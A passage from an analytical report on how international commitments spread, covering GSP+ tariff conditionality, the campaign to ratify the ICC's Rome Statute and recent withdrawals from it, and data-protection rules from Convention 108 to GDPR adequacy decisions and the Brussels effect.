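The additions to the list include the convention on the rights of persons with disabilities and the protocol on child soldiers, and the Paris climate agreement replaces the Kyoto Protocol. All eight current members had already ratified the disability convention and joined the Paris agreement. This is little evidence that tariffs influenced them, because almost every other country had done the same. The list still omits the UN convention on migrant workers, which no EU member state has ratified. None of the additions concerns AI. The Commission must report on the law by January 2033 and may then reconsider the list, so an AI treaty is unlikely to gain this kind of backing much before then.

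The rule on returning migrants weakens the link between the tariff cuts and the norms that the scheme is meant to spread. If a country persistently fails to take back citizens who are in the EU illegally, the Commission can suspend its tariff cuts after at least twelve months of talks. The rule applies to the least-developed countries from 2029. A government could keep all its human rights promises and still lose its tariff cuts, or it could cooperate on migration and hope for leniency on prison conditions.

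Countries also lose the tariff cuts when they grow richer. The World Bank has now classed Mongolia as upper-middle-income for two years and Cabo Verde for one, and either would leave the scheme after a third consecutive year in that class. The Philippines is expected to leave through a trade agreement. Their ratifications will remain in force after the tariff cuts end, so these countries could show whether a norm adopted in return for a reward survives without it.

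The eight current members keep GSP+ until the end of 2028 and must reapply before then to extend it. Daily FT's *Re-applying for EU GSP+ trade concession* (2026) reports that Sri Lanka intends to reapply and is preparing reforms that include repealing the Prevention of Terrorism Act.

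## The campaign to ratify the International Criminal Court statute

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression when their own countries are unable or unwilling to do so. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998, puts leaders at greater personal risk than the UN human rights treaties do, because a president whose country joins can be imprisoned. Joining brought no tariff cuts, and the United States later cut aid to some of the states that joined. Even so, more than sixty states ratified the statute within four years, after an unusually well-organised campaign by governments and non-governmental organisations (NGOs).

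### The coalition and the vote in Rome

In 1989 Trinidad and Tobago asked the UN General Assembly to consider an international criminal court, mainly to try drug traffickers. The UN's temporary tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda, founded in 1993 and 1994, showed that such courts could work. In 1994 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished a cautious draft statute for a permanent court. Under the draft, states could choose whether to accept the court's jurisdiction over most crimes, and the prosecutor could not start a case without a complaint from a state or a referral from the Security Council.

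Two coalitions wanted a stronger court. About 25 NGOs founded the Coalition for the International Criminal Court in New York in 1995, with William Pace of the World Federalist Movement as its convenor, and by 1998 it had about 800 member organisations. Governments formed the Like-Minded Group, which grew to about sixty states, including Canada, Norway, Germany, Argentina and South Africa. After its change of government in 1997, Britain became the only permanent member of the Security Council to join. The group wanted a prosecutor who could open cases independently, jurisdiction that came automatically with membership, and no Security Council veto over prosecutions.

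The governments could vote and chair meetings. Philippe Kirsch of Canada, for example, ran the main negotiating committee at the Rome conference in June and July 1998. More than 200 NGOs sent staff to Rome, where they followed each part of the text through its working group and published running counts of which states supported which option. A two-person delegation from a small country could not attend a dozen parallel meetings, but it could read the Coalition's notes. No Peace Without Justice, an Italian campaign group, also lent lawyers to several delegations.

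On the last night of the conference, the United States proposed that the court should need the consent of the accused's government if that government had not joined the treaty. Norway moved to take no action on the proposal and won by 113 votes to 17. The conference then adopted the statute by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. It did not record how each country voted, but the United States, China and Israel said they had voted against the statute. Under a consensus rule, any one of them could have blocked it.

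*Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court* (Simmons and Danner, 2010) describes how the final statute gives governments few ways to protect themselves from the court. The court can try crimes committed on a member's territory or by its nationals after 1 July 2002. The prosecutor can start a case without a request from any state, heads of state have no immunity, and the statute forbids reservations. The one temporary exception lets a new member reject jurisdiction over war crimes for seven years. France insisted on this exception, and only France and Colombia had used it by 2010. Governments that hope to use the court against rebels must refer the whole conflict, including the conduct of their own troops.

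The main reassurance for governments is complementarity, which gives a country's own courts the first chance to handle a case. The ICC can take the case only if that country is not genuinely investigating or prosecuting it. But the ICC's judges decide whether a national investigation is genuine, so complementarity does not guarantee that a government can keep a case out of the ICC.

### The race to sixty ratifications

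The statute needed sixty ratifications to enter into force. Senegal ratified first, in February 1999, but only six states had ratified by the end of that year and 27 by the end of 2000. States signed much faster, and 139 had done so by the deadline of 31 December 2000. On 11 April 2002 ten states, including Bosnia and Herzegovina, Cambodia, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Niger, deposited their ratifications together at a ceremony in New York. This took the total from 56 to 66 and let all ten share the credit for creating the court. The statute entered into force on 1 July 2002 with 76 parties.

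Sixty states were just under a third of the UN's members in 2002, roughly the share at which Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm reaches its tipping point. Ratifications then slowed, whereas under their pattern they should have accelerated. Seventy-six states joined in the first four years and another 51 over the next 23. Membership became normal in Europe, Latin America and much of Africa, but most of Asia and the Middle East stayed out, as did the United States, Russia, China and India.

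### How the campaign recruited states

After the Rome conference, the Coalition turned from drafting the statute to persuading states to ratify it, partly with money from the European Union and friendly governments. It focused on selected countries, at one stage a new one each month. Its members around the world wrote to that country's president and ministers, while local groups explained what was holding up ratification. The obstacle could be a lack of interest, opposition from the army, or a bill that had sat on a minister's desk for a year. Choosing countries where ratification was already close made good use of a small staff, but it makes the campaign's influence hard to measure, since some of those countries would have ratified anyway.

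Parliamentarians for Global Action, a New York-based network of legislators, relied on its own members to get the treaty through parliaments. A member could question the foreign minister, get the treaty onto a committee's agenda or introduce a bill, none of which a foreign NGO could do. The network also brought together legislators from different countries, so that those from a country that had ratified could explain to the others how they had dealt with the army's objections.

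In regional pledges, governments promised their neighbours that they would support the court. Southern African ministers agreed on common principles for it in 1997, and representatives of some 25 African states declared their support in Dakar in February 1998. In June 2001 the EU's governments committed to promoting ratification worldwide. All fifteen EU members had ratified by the time the statute entered into force, and nine of the ten countries that joined the EU in 2004 had ratified by the time they joined. But these pledges could not bind parliaments, and the tenth country, the Czech Republic, did not ratify until 2009.

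Constitutions were a harder problem because many forbade extraditing citizens, gave the head of state immunity or ruled out life imprisonment, which the court can impose. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, reported on these conflicts around the end of 2000 and compared how countries had handled them. France added a single sentence to its constitution accepting the court's jurisdiction, instead of amending several articles separately. Germany changed its ban on extraditing citizens, and Ireland held a referendum. Some governments accepted that, under their constitutions, handing a suspect to an international court was "surrender" rather than extradition.

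Legal advice could not overcome every obstacle. In 2001 Ukraine's constitutional court found that the constitution did not allow a foreign body to supplement Ukrainian courts. An amendment removed that obstacle in 2019, but Ukraine became a member only in January 2025, almost three years into Russia's full-scale invasion. Ukraine used the seven-year exception for war crimes by its own nationals.

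Legislators also had work to do after ratification. The court has no police, so it depends on national officers to arrest suspects, and those officers need authority under national law. A country whose criminal code lacks crimes against humanity may also be unable to try its own citizens for them, which makes the ICC more likely to take the case. Campaigners therefore told governments that disliked the court that they could best keep it out by passing a good statute at home.

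The Commonwealth Secretariat, which serves a group of mostly former British colonies, drafted a model law for implementing the Rome Statute in 2004 and revised it in 2011. The model law makes the Rome Statute's crimes offences in national law, removes official immunity, and sets out how police and judges should handle requests for arrest or evidence. It suits countries that, like Britain, must pass a law before their courts can apply a treaty. A small justice ministry could adapt the text in weeks instead of drafting a hundred sections from scratch. Passing the law still required political will, and many parties to the Rome Statute still have no full implementing act.

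### Uganda, from signature to statute

Uganda signed the statute in March 1999 and ratified it on 14 June 2002, while its army was fighting the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group notorious for abducting children. In December 2003, Uganda became the first state to refer a conflict on its own territory to the court. According to Simmons and Danner, it referred the rebels' crimes, but the prosecutor quickly made clear he would examine all crimes in northern Uganda, which implicitly included the army's.

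Uganda had no law for carrying out its duties under the statute. The government introduced a bill in 2004, which lapsed before the 2006 election, and then introduced another. By then it was holding peace talks with the rebels, whose leaders wanted the ICC's arrest warrants lifted, so it was a bad time to pass a law on surrendering suspects. Parliament finally passed the International Criminal Court Act in March 2010, and President Yoweri Museveni signed it on 25 May. Six days later the statute's members opened their first review conference, in Kampala. Hosting it without such a law would have embarrassed Uganda, and that deadline probably did more to get the act passed than the legal duty the country had been under for eight years.

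The act closely follows New Zealand's law of 2000. It gives Ugandan courts jurisdiction over the crimes in the Rome Statute and says that a suspect's official position is no ground for refusing surrender to the court. Uganda had also signed and ratified the statute, yet it failed to meet its obligation to arrest Omar al-Bashir, the Sudanese president whom the court wanted for genocide, when Museveni received him in 2016 and again in 2017.

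### The American counter-campaign

Bill Clinton signed the statute on the last possible day, 31 December 2000, without recommending ratification. In May 2002 George W. Bush's administration told the UN that the United States did not intend to become a party, in order to end the country's duties as a signatory. The administration mainly worried that the court could try American soldiers for acts on a member's territory even though the United States had never joined.

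The administration then asked governments around the world, members and non-members alike, to promise never to surrender Americans to the court. It relied on article 98 of the statute, which bars the court from requesting a surrender that would make a state break certain international agreements. American lawyers said these included the new promises. The EU and many legal scholars replied that the article applied only to agreements about people a state had sent abroad officially, such as soldiers at a foreign base, while the American text covered all US citizens and some foreign contractors.

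The American Service-Members' Protection Act, which Congress passed in August 2002, banned military aid to members of the court from July 2003 unless they signed an agreement not to surrender Americans to it or the president granted a waiver. The act exempted NATO members, other major allies and Taiwan. On 1 July 2003 the administration suspended about $48 million in aid to 35 countries. A further law at the end of 2004 extended the penalty to some economic aid. More than 100 governments eventually signed agreements, including over forty members of the court, among them Uganda.

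Kelley (2007), in *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?*, examined why some states signed the agreement the United States offered and others refused. American power and the threat to military aid explained only part of the pattern. Many governments that refused spoke of the court's moral value, and those with a strong rule of law at home stressed that they had to keep the commitment they had made. Kelley concluded that states' preferences are partly moral, and that treaties both constrain the states that join and attract states that would have behaved the same way anyway. The American offer made these two effects unusually easy to separate, because it gave governments a new reason to weaken a promise they had already made.

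In this respect Kelley's evidence is better than the statistics on whether ratification improves conduct. But reasons given in public are weak evidence of motives, since a government that refused out of dislike for Bush would also talk about principle. Many of the states with the strongest courts were also NATO members or major allies that had no military aid to lose, and EU governments were urging one another not to sign. Countries that lost aid by refusing are therefore better evidence. Costa Rica asked the United States to spare it from the freeze on military aid but still would not sign. Kenya and South Africa also refused and lost aid. Botswana, another member with a good reputation for the rule of law, signed, though its government denied it for several days.

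The penalties also hurt the United States. American commanders complained that they were losing contact with officers in Latin America and Africa, whom other countries were now inviting to train. Bush began waiving the restrictions in 2006. By the time Congress dropped the ban on military aid in 2008, no member had left the court.

### Which governments joined

Simmons and Danner tried to explain why many of the countries most likely to face prosecution joined the court, even though they had the most obvious reason to stay out. Peaceful states such as the Scandinavian countries could join easily because they did not expect their citizens to be tried. Governments at war might have hoped to see their enemies prosecuted, but the statute exposed them to prosecution too.

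Simmons and Danner explain ratification by applying the theory of credible commitment to civil war. If no court in the country would punish another massacre, rebels have little reason to believe a president who promises to stop massacring villagers. Joining the ICC makes the promise more believable because it exposes the president personally to prosecution for another massacre. A government with strong courts and a free press gains less from joining, because these can already make its promises believable, and it still takes on the risk of prosecution.

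They tested this with a hazard model, which estimates how likely a state that has not yet ratified is to do so at each point in time, and how features such as a recent civil war change that likelihood. The states that joined most readily were those with little risk of a case and those with recent civil conflict and governments that nobody at home could hold to account. Other things equal, these autocracies were more likely to join than democracies with similar conflicts. India, Israel and Turkey, which had elections and internal conflicts, fit the pattern by staying out. In the second group, ratification was also associated with tentative steps towards peace talks and less violence.

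Terrence Chapman and Stephen Chaudoin reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Ratification Patterns and the International Criminal Court* (2013). They found that democracies with little internal violence were the most likely to join, and that autocracies with weak legal systems and a history of violence tended to avoid the court. Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different groups of states. An autocracy with a recent war may be more likely to join than a democracy with one, as Simmons and Danner say, and still less likely to join than a peaceful autocracy. But Simmons and Danner also ranked the most vulnerable states among the readiest to join, which is hard to reconcile with Chapman and Chaudoin's finding.

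The court's early cases also count against the credible commitment reading. Uganda, the Democratic Republic of Congo and the Central African Republic all referred their own conflicts to the court, and its prosecutors then charged rebels, militia leaders and opposition politicians, but no serving president or minister from the three countries. Governments that expected this risked less by joining than the text of the statute suggests. The link between ratification and peace doesn't show that the court reduced violence, because a government that already wants to negotiate may both join the court and reduce the violence. Credible commitment plausibly explains some ratifications, such as those made during peace talks, but it is a doubtful explanation for the whole group.

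### Leaving the court

A state can withdraw by writing to the UN Secretary-General, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later. No withdrawal took effect in 2025 or 2026, but more are pending than ever. Israel National News' *Trump's campaign against ICC gains Momentum as Tajikistan moves to leave* (2026) reported 125 members on 23 November 2026, including seven that had started to leave.

| Country | Notice or announcement | Takes effect |
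|---|---|---|
| Burundi | October 2016 | October 2017 |
| Philippines | March 2018 | March 2019 |
| Hungary | June 2025 | Cancelled in May 2026 |
| Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger | Announced September 2025, notified June 2026 | June 2027 |
| Venezuela | July 2026 | July 2027 |
| Chad | July 2026 | 2027 |
| Naoero (formerly Nauru) | September 2026 | 2027 |
| Tajikistan | 20 November 2026 | 20 November 2027 |

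The United States began a second and harsher campaign against the court in July 2026, after the court had issued warrants for Israeli leaders over the war in Gaza. It now asks members to leave, whereas in the 2000s it had asked only for an exemption for Americans. The campaign includes threats to reduce foreign and security aid to countries that keep supporting the court, according to the Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Wave of Withdrawals and New US Campaign Threaten Victims' Access to Justice*. Anderson (2026) reported in *The US campaign against the ICC is heating up* that on 22 September Donald Trump called on every member to withdraw. On 9 October the United States placed sanctions on the court as a whole, which left it in "survival mode", according to Anderson's *US sanctions* (2026). The members had already moved their annual assembly from New York to The Hague because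 American sanctions and visa limits would have kept some participants away (International Criminal Court, *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties*, 2026).

Chad is the clearest case of a state leaving under this pressure. Quell (2026), in *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*, quotes its foreign minister as saying that an American official called on 23 July and asked Chad to reconsider its membership. Chad announced its withdrawal four days later. Venezuela's motives are harder to tell apart. US forces captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, and Washington is backing talks on the country's future, but the court was also investigating Venezuela's security forces. Three days after Trump's September appeal, Reuters' *Only Naoero heeds Trump’s call to abandon ICC* (2026) named only one country that had followed it, Naoero,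 a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people.

Reuters' *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026) attributes that withdrawal to American pressure as well, but Russia is at least as good an explanation. The court has sought Vladimir Putin's arrest since 2023 over the deportation of Ukrainian children. Tajikistan received him in October 2025, and the court criticised it in March 2026 for failing to arrest him. Tajikistan gave notice of withdrawal on 20 November, and Meduza's *On day of Putin’s visit, Tajikistan notifies UN of withdrawal* (2026) reports that Putin was in the country that day.

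Other governments have also found the duty to arrest foreign leaders awkward. South Africa gave notice of withdrawal in 2016, a year after it let al-Bashir leave the country, and Hungary announced its exit in April 2025 during a visit by Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, whom the court also wanted. Simmons and Danner analysed joining as a promise about a government's own violence, but for these members much of the burden turned out to be arresting other countries' leaders.

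Most of the states now leaving resemble the ones that Simmons and Danner thought had joined to limit their own conduct. Tajikistan ratified in 2000, three years after its civil war ended, and Chad ratified in 2006, during one. The juntas that gave notice in Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger had seized power long after their countries joined, and they accuse the court of "neocolonial repression". Mel O'Brien, a professor of international law, told Quell that these rulers want to avoid accountability for what they do to their own people. Because later governments can leave at a year's notice, joining is a weaker commitment than the theory assumes.

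Ratification still matters if a country later leaves, because the court can still prosecute crimes committed during membership. Rodrigo Duterte took the Philippines out of the court in 2019 while its prosecutor was examining the killings in his war on drugs. He is now in the court's custody on charges of crimes against humanity, and Quell reported that his trial was due to open in November 2026. The court's investigation of Venezuela will also continue. Withdrawal therefore mainly protects leaders from prosecution for what they do after it takes effect.

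The one-year notice period also gives a country time to change its mind. Gambia cancelled its withdrawal in 2017 after voters removed the president who had ordered it, and South Africa cancelled its own after a court ruled that the government needed parliament's approval. Hungary came closer to leaving. Its parliament voted in May 2025 to withdraw, with effect from 2 June 2026 (International IDEA, 2025). Péter Magyar won the April 2026 election and promised to stop the exit. Parliament then repealed the withdrawal law by 133 votes to 37, just ahead of the deadline (De Ruiter and Racz, 2026, *Hungarian lawmakers vote to reverse exit from ICC initiated by Orbán*).

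## Data protection, from Convention 108 to the GDPR

Data-protection laws limit what governments and companies may do with information about people, and let people see and correct what others hold about them. More countries have passed such a law than have joined the International Criminal Court, although no coalition campaigned for these laws on the scale of the campaign for the court. European data-protection rules spread through a treaty and through the European market. The treaty, the Council of Europe's Convention 108 of 1981, is open to states outside Europe. The market matters because EU law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries that protect it poorly, so a country whose companies want to handle Europeans' data has a reason to adopt similar rules.

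Some of these laws already protect people where AI is used. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that seriously affects them, such as a refusal of credit. The right has exceptions, for example where the person has explicitly consented.

### The treaty

Sweden passed the first national data-privacy law in 1973, and other European countries soon followed with different rules. Some of these laws let regulators stop data from leaving the country, which worried companies starting to link computers across borders. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened Convention 108 for signature in January 1981. It entered into force in October 1985, after five ratifications.

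Each party to Convention 108 must write a set of principles into its own law. Anyone who processes personal data must obtain it fairly, use it only for stated and legitimate purposes, keep it accurate, and delete or anonymise it once the purpose no longer requires it. Data on health, religion or political opinions needs extra safeguards. In return, other parties generally cannot block transfers of personal data to that party on privacy grounds alone, a practical benefit that the UN human rights treaties do not offer.

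The convention always allowed the Council of Europe to invite other states to join, but its officials did not promote membership outside Europe until 2008, according to *The Globalization of Convention 108*. Before a state can join, a committee of the existing parties examines its law. The Council of Europe's *Parties* lists the committee's opinions on nine non-European applicants. Eight joined between 2013 and 2019: Uruguay, Mauritius, Senegal, Tunisia, Cabo Verde, Mexico, Morocco and Argentina. The ninth, Burkina Faso, has not joined. The convention now has 55 parties.

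This check makes the convention harder to join than the UN treaties, which a government can ratify without any relevant law. But the committee has little power over a state once it has joined, so a party that passes a good law and then barely funds its regulator risks little.

### How an adequacy decision works

The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive took much of its content from Convention 108. The Council of Europe cites the Directive's preamble, according to which the Directive's principles give substance to and amplify those of the Convention. The Directive also restricted exports of personal data outside the EU, and the GDPR, which replaced it, kept that restriction.

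An adequacy decision lifts the restriction for one country. The European Commission says data can then flow there without further safeguards, as it does between EU members. Without such a decision, a company normally has to sign standard contract terms with the recipient and check that the foreign country's laws do not make those terms ineffective. A small software firm bidding for European customers may not be able to afford the lawyers for this, though a large bank can.

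The process usually starts with a request from the foreign government or with talks between it and the Commission. Besides the country's privacy statute, officials then have to consider the rule of law, access to justice and respect for human rights, as the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, noted in a letter to the Commission (EDPB (2024)). They also look at whether police and intelligence agencies can obtain the data, whether an independent regulator can enforce the law, and which treaties the country has joined. Since 2015 a country has had to provide protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though it may do so by different means.

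If the findings are favourable, the Commission drafts a decision and asks the Board for a non-binding opinion. Representatives of the member states then vote on the draft and can block it by qualified majority. The European Parliament can pass a critical resolution but has no veto. The foreign government can strengthen its case during this process by giving written assurances or adding rules that apply only to European data.

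The Commission must review each decision at least every four years, and can suspend or repeal it if protection declines. Its reviews have been slow and lenient. *Global data privacy 2025* (Greenleaf, 2025) reports that the Commission did not finish checking the 11 decisions left over from the Directive until January 2024, more than five years after the GDPR took effect, and that it kept all of them. The Board did not dispute the results, but told the Commission it could have described parts of its assessment in more detail.

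Courts have been much tougher than the Commission. In 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish regulator that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where Edward Snowden's leaks had just revealed mass surveillance. The regulator refused to investigate because the Commission had found in 2000 that American companies following the "Safe Harbour" principles gave adequate protection. Schrems challenged this in court, and the Irish judges referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice. It ruled in October 2015 that national regulators must examine such complaints, that only the Court of Justice can annul an adequacy decision, and that the Safe Harbour decision was invalid.

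The Commission approved a replacement, the Privacy Shield, in 2016. The court struck that down too, in July 2020, because American surveillance programmes went further than necessary and Europeans had no effective way to challenge them in court. A third arrangement followed in 2023. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025 against a challenge by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, who then appealed.

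These rulings make adequacy a more serious form of conditionality than the GSP+ tariff cuts, which the Commission and the member states can leave in place for diplomatic reasons. The United States, the EU's largest trading partner, twice lost its adequacy decision after one student's legal complaint, because of its conduct rather than the text of a privacy law. It still did not have to accept European rules in full. Each time, it offered new assurances, and the Commission approved a new arrangement.

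### Recital 105 and the link between the routes

Recital 105 of the GDPR, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its binding articles, connects the two routes. It says that when the Commission assesses a country, accession to Convention 108 and its additional protocol "should be taken into account" (privacy-regulation.eu, *Recital 105 EU GDPR*). Joining the treaty therefore counts in a country's favour but does not guarantee an adequacy finding.

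The record so far suggests that joining Convention 108 does little to help a country obtain an adequacy decision from the European Commission. Of the eight non-European parties, only Argentina and Uruguay had one when the Commission finished its review in January 2024. Both had obtained it before they joined the convention, Argentina by 16 years and Uruguay by less than one. Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea all obtained adequacy decisions without joining.

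### Uruguay's path

Uruguay, a country of about 3.4 million people that exports software and office services, has taken both routes.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2008 | Passes a general data-protection law |
| October 2008 | Asks the European Commission for an adequacy decision |
| 2010 | EU regulators give a favourable opinion |
| August 2012 | Obtains adequacy |
| April 2013 | Accedes to Convention 108, the first non-European state to do so |
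| August 2021 | Ratifies the modernised convention, known as 108+ |
| January 2024 | Keeps adequacy after the Commission's review |
| September 2025 | Signs the Council of Europe's AI convention |

Uruguay asked the European Commission for an adequacy decision two months after passing its data protection law. That timing is the best evidence of what its government wanted, and it very likely drafted the law with adequacy in mind. The assessment then took almost four years. According to the *Commission Implementing Decision of 21 August 2012* (2012), Uruguay's 1967 constitution does not expressly mention privacy, but its list of rights is open-ended, so the Commission could treat privacy as protected. The Commission also relied on Uruguay's assurances about how it would interpret parts of its law, as Hunton's *European Commission Finds Uruguay Data Protection Law Provides Adequate Safeguards*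 records.

Uruguay already had adequacy when it joined Convention 108, so market access explains this step less easily. The Council of Europe wanted a member from outside the continent. Its official Jörg Polakiewicz, visiting Uruguay for a conference of privacy regulators in 2012, said accession would be "a key step towards the global promotion of the convention" (MercoPress (2012)). Uruguay gained the prestige of being the first non-European member and a seat on the treaty's committee, whereas adequacy gives a country no say over EU law.

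Uruguay's ratification of Convention 108+ again fits a material motive. Starting in 2018, the country had added duties to its law, including notification of data breaches, and in 2021 the Commission was still deciding whether Uruguay met the GDPR's standard. Ratification could count in the country's favour under recital 105.

In November 2023 Uruguay's regulator also recognised South Korea and the American companies in the newest EU-US arrangement as adequate, citing the European Commission's findings, according to IAPP's *Uruguay hands out adequacy decisions* (2023). Relying on the Commission's conclusions saves a small regulator a great deal of work. But if the Court of Justice annuls an EU-US adequacy decision for the third time, Uruguay will have to decide whether to withdraw its recognition of the American companies.

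Uruguay was the first Latin American country to sign the AI convention, alongside 16 other signatories, according to CADE's *Uruguay becomes first Latin American country to sign global AI treaty*. No one offered it better market access in return. The most likely explanation is that, after more than a decade of dealings with the Council of Europe, Uruguay had officials who knew the organisation and a reputation for joining early. That would be closer to persuasion or acculturation than to a reward. A signature alone also required little of Uruguay.

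### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, introduced the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules through markets. Speaking to the Revue Européenne du Droit, Bradford defined its main form, the de facto Brussels effect, as the EU's "unilateral ability to regulate global markets" by setting standards. Companies that want European customers must follow EU law, because they cannot move those customers elsewhere as they could a factory or a bank account. If a company finds it cheaper to follow one strict standard everywhere than to run different systems in different countries, it will also apply the European rule to customers outside the EU's jurisdiction.

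The de jure Brussels effect occurs when foreign legislatures copy EU rules. In Bradford's account, it often follows from the de facto effect, because companies that already meet the European standard want their domestic competitors to bear the same cost. A Cato Institute review of Bradford's book gives the example of American technology firms, which first worried about the cost of the GDPR and then lobbied Congress to use it as a model. The difference between the two effects matters to customers because a company that voluntarily offers Kenyans the European settings can withdraw them next year, while a Kenyan statute gives customers a right they can enforce at home.

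The evidence for voluntary compliance is mixed. In May 2018 Microsoft extended the GDPR's main rights to its consumer customers worldwide. Companies also became better at answering Canadians who asked to see their own data, although the regulation does not cover Canadians at home. But that same spring Facebook moved the contracts of about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish subsidiary to its American parent company, which took those users outside the GDPR's reach. Companies can work out roughly where a user is from an internet address, so they can often treat Europeans differently at little cost. In those cases Bradford's theory predicts that the rules will not spread.

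Adequacy does not fit neatly into either form of the Brussels effect, which needs no EU decision about any particular country. A country that seeks adequacy changes its law in return for a reward, and the Commission decides whether to grant that reward.

### What the counts of privacy laws show

Graham Greenleaf, an Australian law professor who has tracked national privacy laws for many years, counted 172 countries with such laws by March 2025 (Greenleaf 2025, *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws*). An average of 3.3 countries a year have joined the list since 1973, and 5.4 a year since 2020.

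Totals depend on the counting method. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted only 144 countries with such laws at about the same time (Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey, *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*). Its newer directory lists 179 jurisdictions with laws out of 240, but these 240 include many territories that are not states (IAPP, *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory*). By any of these counts, most countries now have a data protection law.

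New laws did not become more frequent, on these figures, after the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, as they should have if the GDPR had caused the spread. The rate of 5.4 a year since 2020 implies that about 145 countries already had a law when 2020 began. *The European model*, published by the French regulator CNIL, counts 81 in 2012, when the Commission had only just proposed the GDPR. That makes roughly eight new countries a year from 2012 to 2019, most of them before the GDPR could have had much effect. The estimate is rough, because researchers later find old laws they had missed, and the pace has to fall eventually as fewer countries remain without a law. But data protection laws were clearly already spreading before the GDPR.

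The content of the laws is better evidence of European influence. CNIL cites Greenleaf's finding that 32 of the 39 non-European laws in 2012 closely resembled the 1995 Directive. Greenleaf later said in MLex's *The GDPR resonates globally, perhaps even more outside Europe than in it* that the GDPR itself had significantly influenced up to 67 countries outside Europe. Even in the United States, which has no general federal privacy law, at least nine states had adopted the GDPR's distinction between a "controller", who decides why and how to use data, and a "processor", who handles it on the controller's behalf.

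Counts of new laws also miss countries that rewrite old ones. Twelve countries passed their first privacy law in 2023 and 2024, but *Global data privacy laws 2025* (Greenleaf, 2025) concluded for the first time that revisions of existing laws had become more important. For example, Albania replaced its 2008 law in December 2024 with one that openly follows the GDPR, according to CEPA, a think tank that maps such laws. But Albania is negotiating to join the EU and has to adopt EU law anyway, so it is a poor example of market forces.

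### Other explanations, and the complaint about power

Many of these laws had little effect for years after they passed. South Africa enacted its privacy law in 2013, but most of it did not take effect until July 2020. India passed its act in 2023 and then had to write the rules that would bring it into force, while Ecuador and Indonesia only recently set up the agencies meant to enforce theirs, according to the IAPP. Counting each country from the day its law passed therefore measures adoption but provides almost no information about compliance.

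Weak regulators are harder to count than missing ones. A regulator that depends on a ministry for its staff and budget will hesitate to fine that ministry, and one with a dozen employees cannot audit a large technology company. The adequacy process checks for such weaknesses, but only about fifteen countries and territories had passed it by the end of 2024. Most other countries with privacy laws have had no comparable outside review. The problem is not confined to poor countries. The regulator in Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, at first rejected Schrems's complaint.

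Well over a hundred countries have passed data protection laws without receiving an adequacy decision, which also counts against the idea that countries copy Europe mainly for free data flows. Some may still hope for a decision, but many had motives of their own. In Latin America, constitutions written after military rule gave citizens the right to demand the files that others hold on them, known as habeas data. Brazil adopted it in 1988, seven years before the Directive. India's law followed a 2017 ruling in which its Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right. CEPA reasonably gives both explanations, that many countries share Europe's concerns and that they want to keep data flowing.

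Paul Schwartz, an American privacy scholar, argues that the EU bargains with other countries and accepts different solutions rather than imposing its rules. *Global Data Privacy* (Schwartz 2019) compares how Japan and the United States negotiated with the EU over data transfers. Japan added stricter rules for data arriving from Europe but did not have to copy the GDPR, and the two sides recognised each other's systems in January 2019. The American arrangements cover only companies that volunteer to follow them.

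*Global Data Privacy* is right about Japan and the United States, but these are two of the world's largest economies and could hurt Europe by refusing to cooperate. Uruguay, which applied with a law largely based on the Directive, had no comparable leverage. Japan and the United States also negotiated knowing that the EU could restrict their data flows, so market power influenced the negotiations even where it did not decide the result.

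ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view and calls the Brussels effect "regulatory imperialism". ITIF, a Washington think tank with funding from technology companies, argues that laws modelled on the GDPR slow the adoption of technology in poorer countries, raise compliance costs and make it harder for local firms to compete with Western ones. The last point is plausible, because a company that already has a compliance department can spread its cost over billions of users. But these laws also protect people from misuse of their data, and counting only the costs cannot show that a country is worse off. Many of these countries also chose European rules for reasons unrelated to pressure.

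The complaint is stronger on the question of who decides. Countries that copied the GDPR had no vote on it, and will have none on the significant reforms the Commission has now proposed. If the EU relaxes its rules, these countries may be left enforcing a stricter version than the EU does. Convention 108 gives non-European members a seat and a vote on its committee, so on this point the treaty is fairer to them than market pressure is. People now also use the term "Brussels effect" when arguing over whether other legislatures will copy the EU's AI Act.

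### Why Convention 108+ is not yet in force

The Council of Europe modernised the treaty with a protocol opened for signature on 10 October 2018. The updated text, known as Convention 108+, adds a duty to report serious data breaches, protection for genetic and biometric data, and a right not to be subject to significant, fully automated decisions without having one's views considered. It also lets people ask for the reasoning behind processing that affects them. The committee of the parties would gain the power to review how members apply the treaty and to assess applicants before they join (Council of Europe).

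An amendment to an existing treaty normally needs every party to agree, and the protocol was due to enter into force once all of them had ratified. The drafters added a fallback. From 11 October 2023, 38 ratifications would be enough, and the new rules would then apply among the states that had ratified. Only 28 had done so by that date. The 34th, Moldova, ratified on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). No other state had followed by 24 November 2026, so the protocol was still four short. The dates in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* give this pattern:

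| Year | New ratifications | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 | 2 |
| 2020 | 8 | 10 |
| 2021 | 5 | 15 |
| 2022 | 5 | 20 |
| 2023 | 11 | 31 |
| 2024 | 0 | 31 |
| 2025 | 2 | 33 |
| 2026, to 24 November | 1 | 34 |

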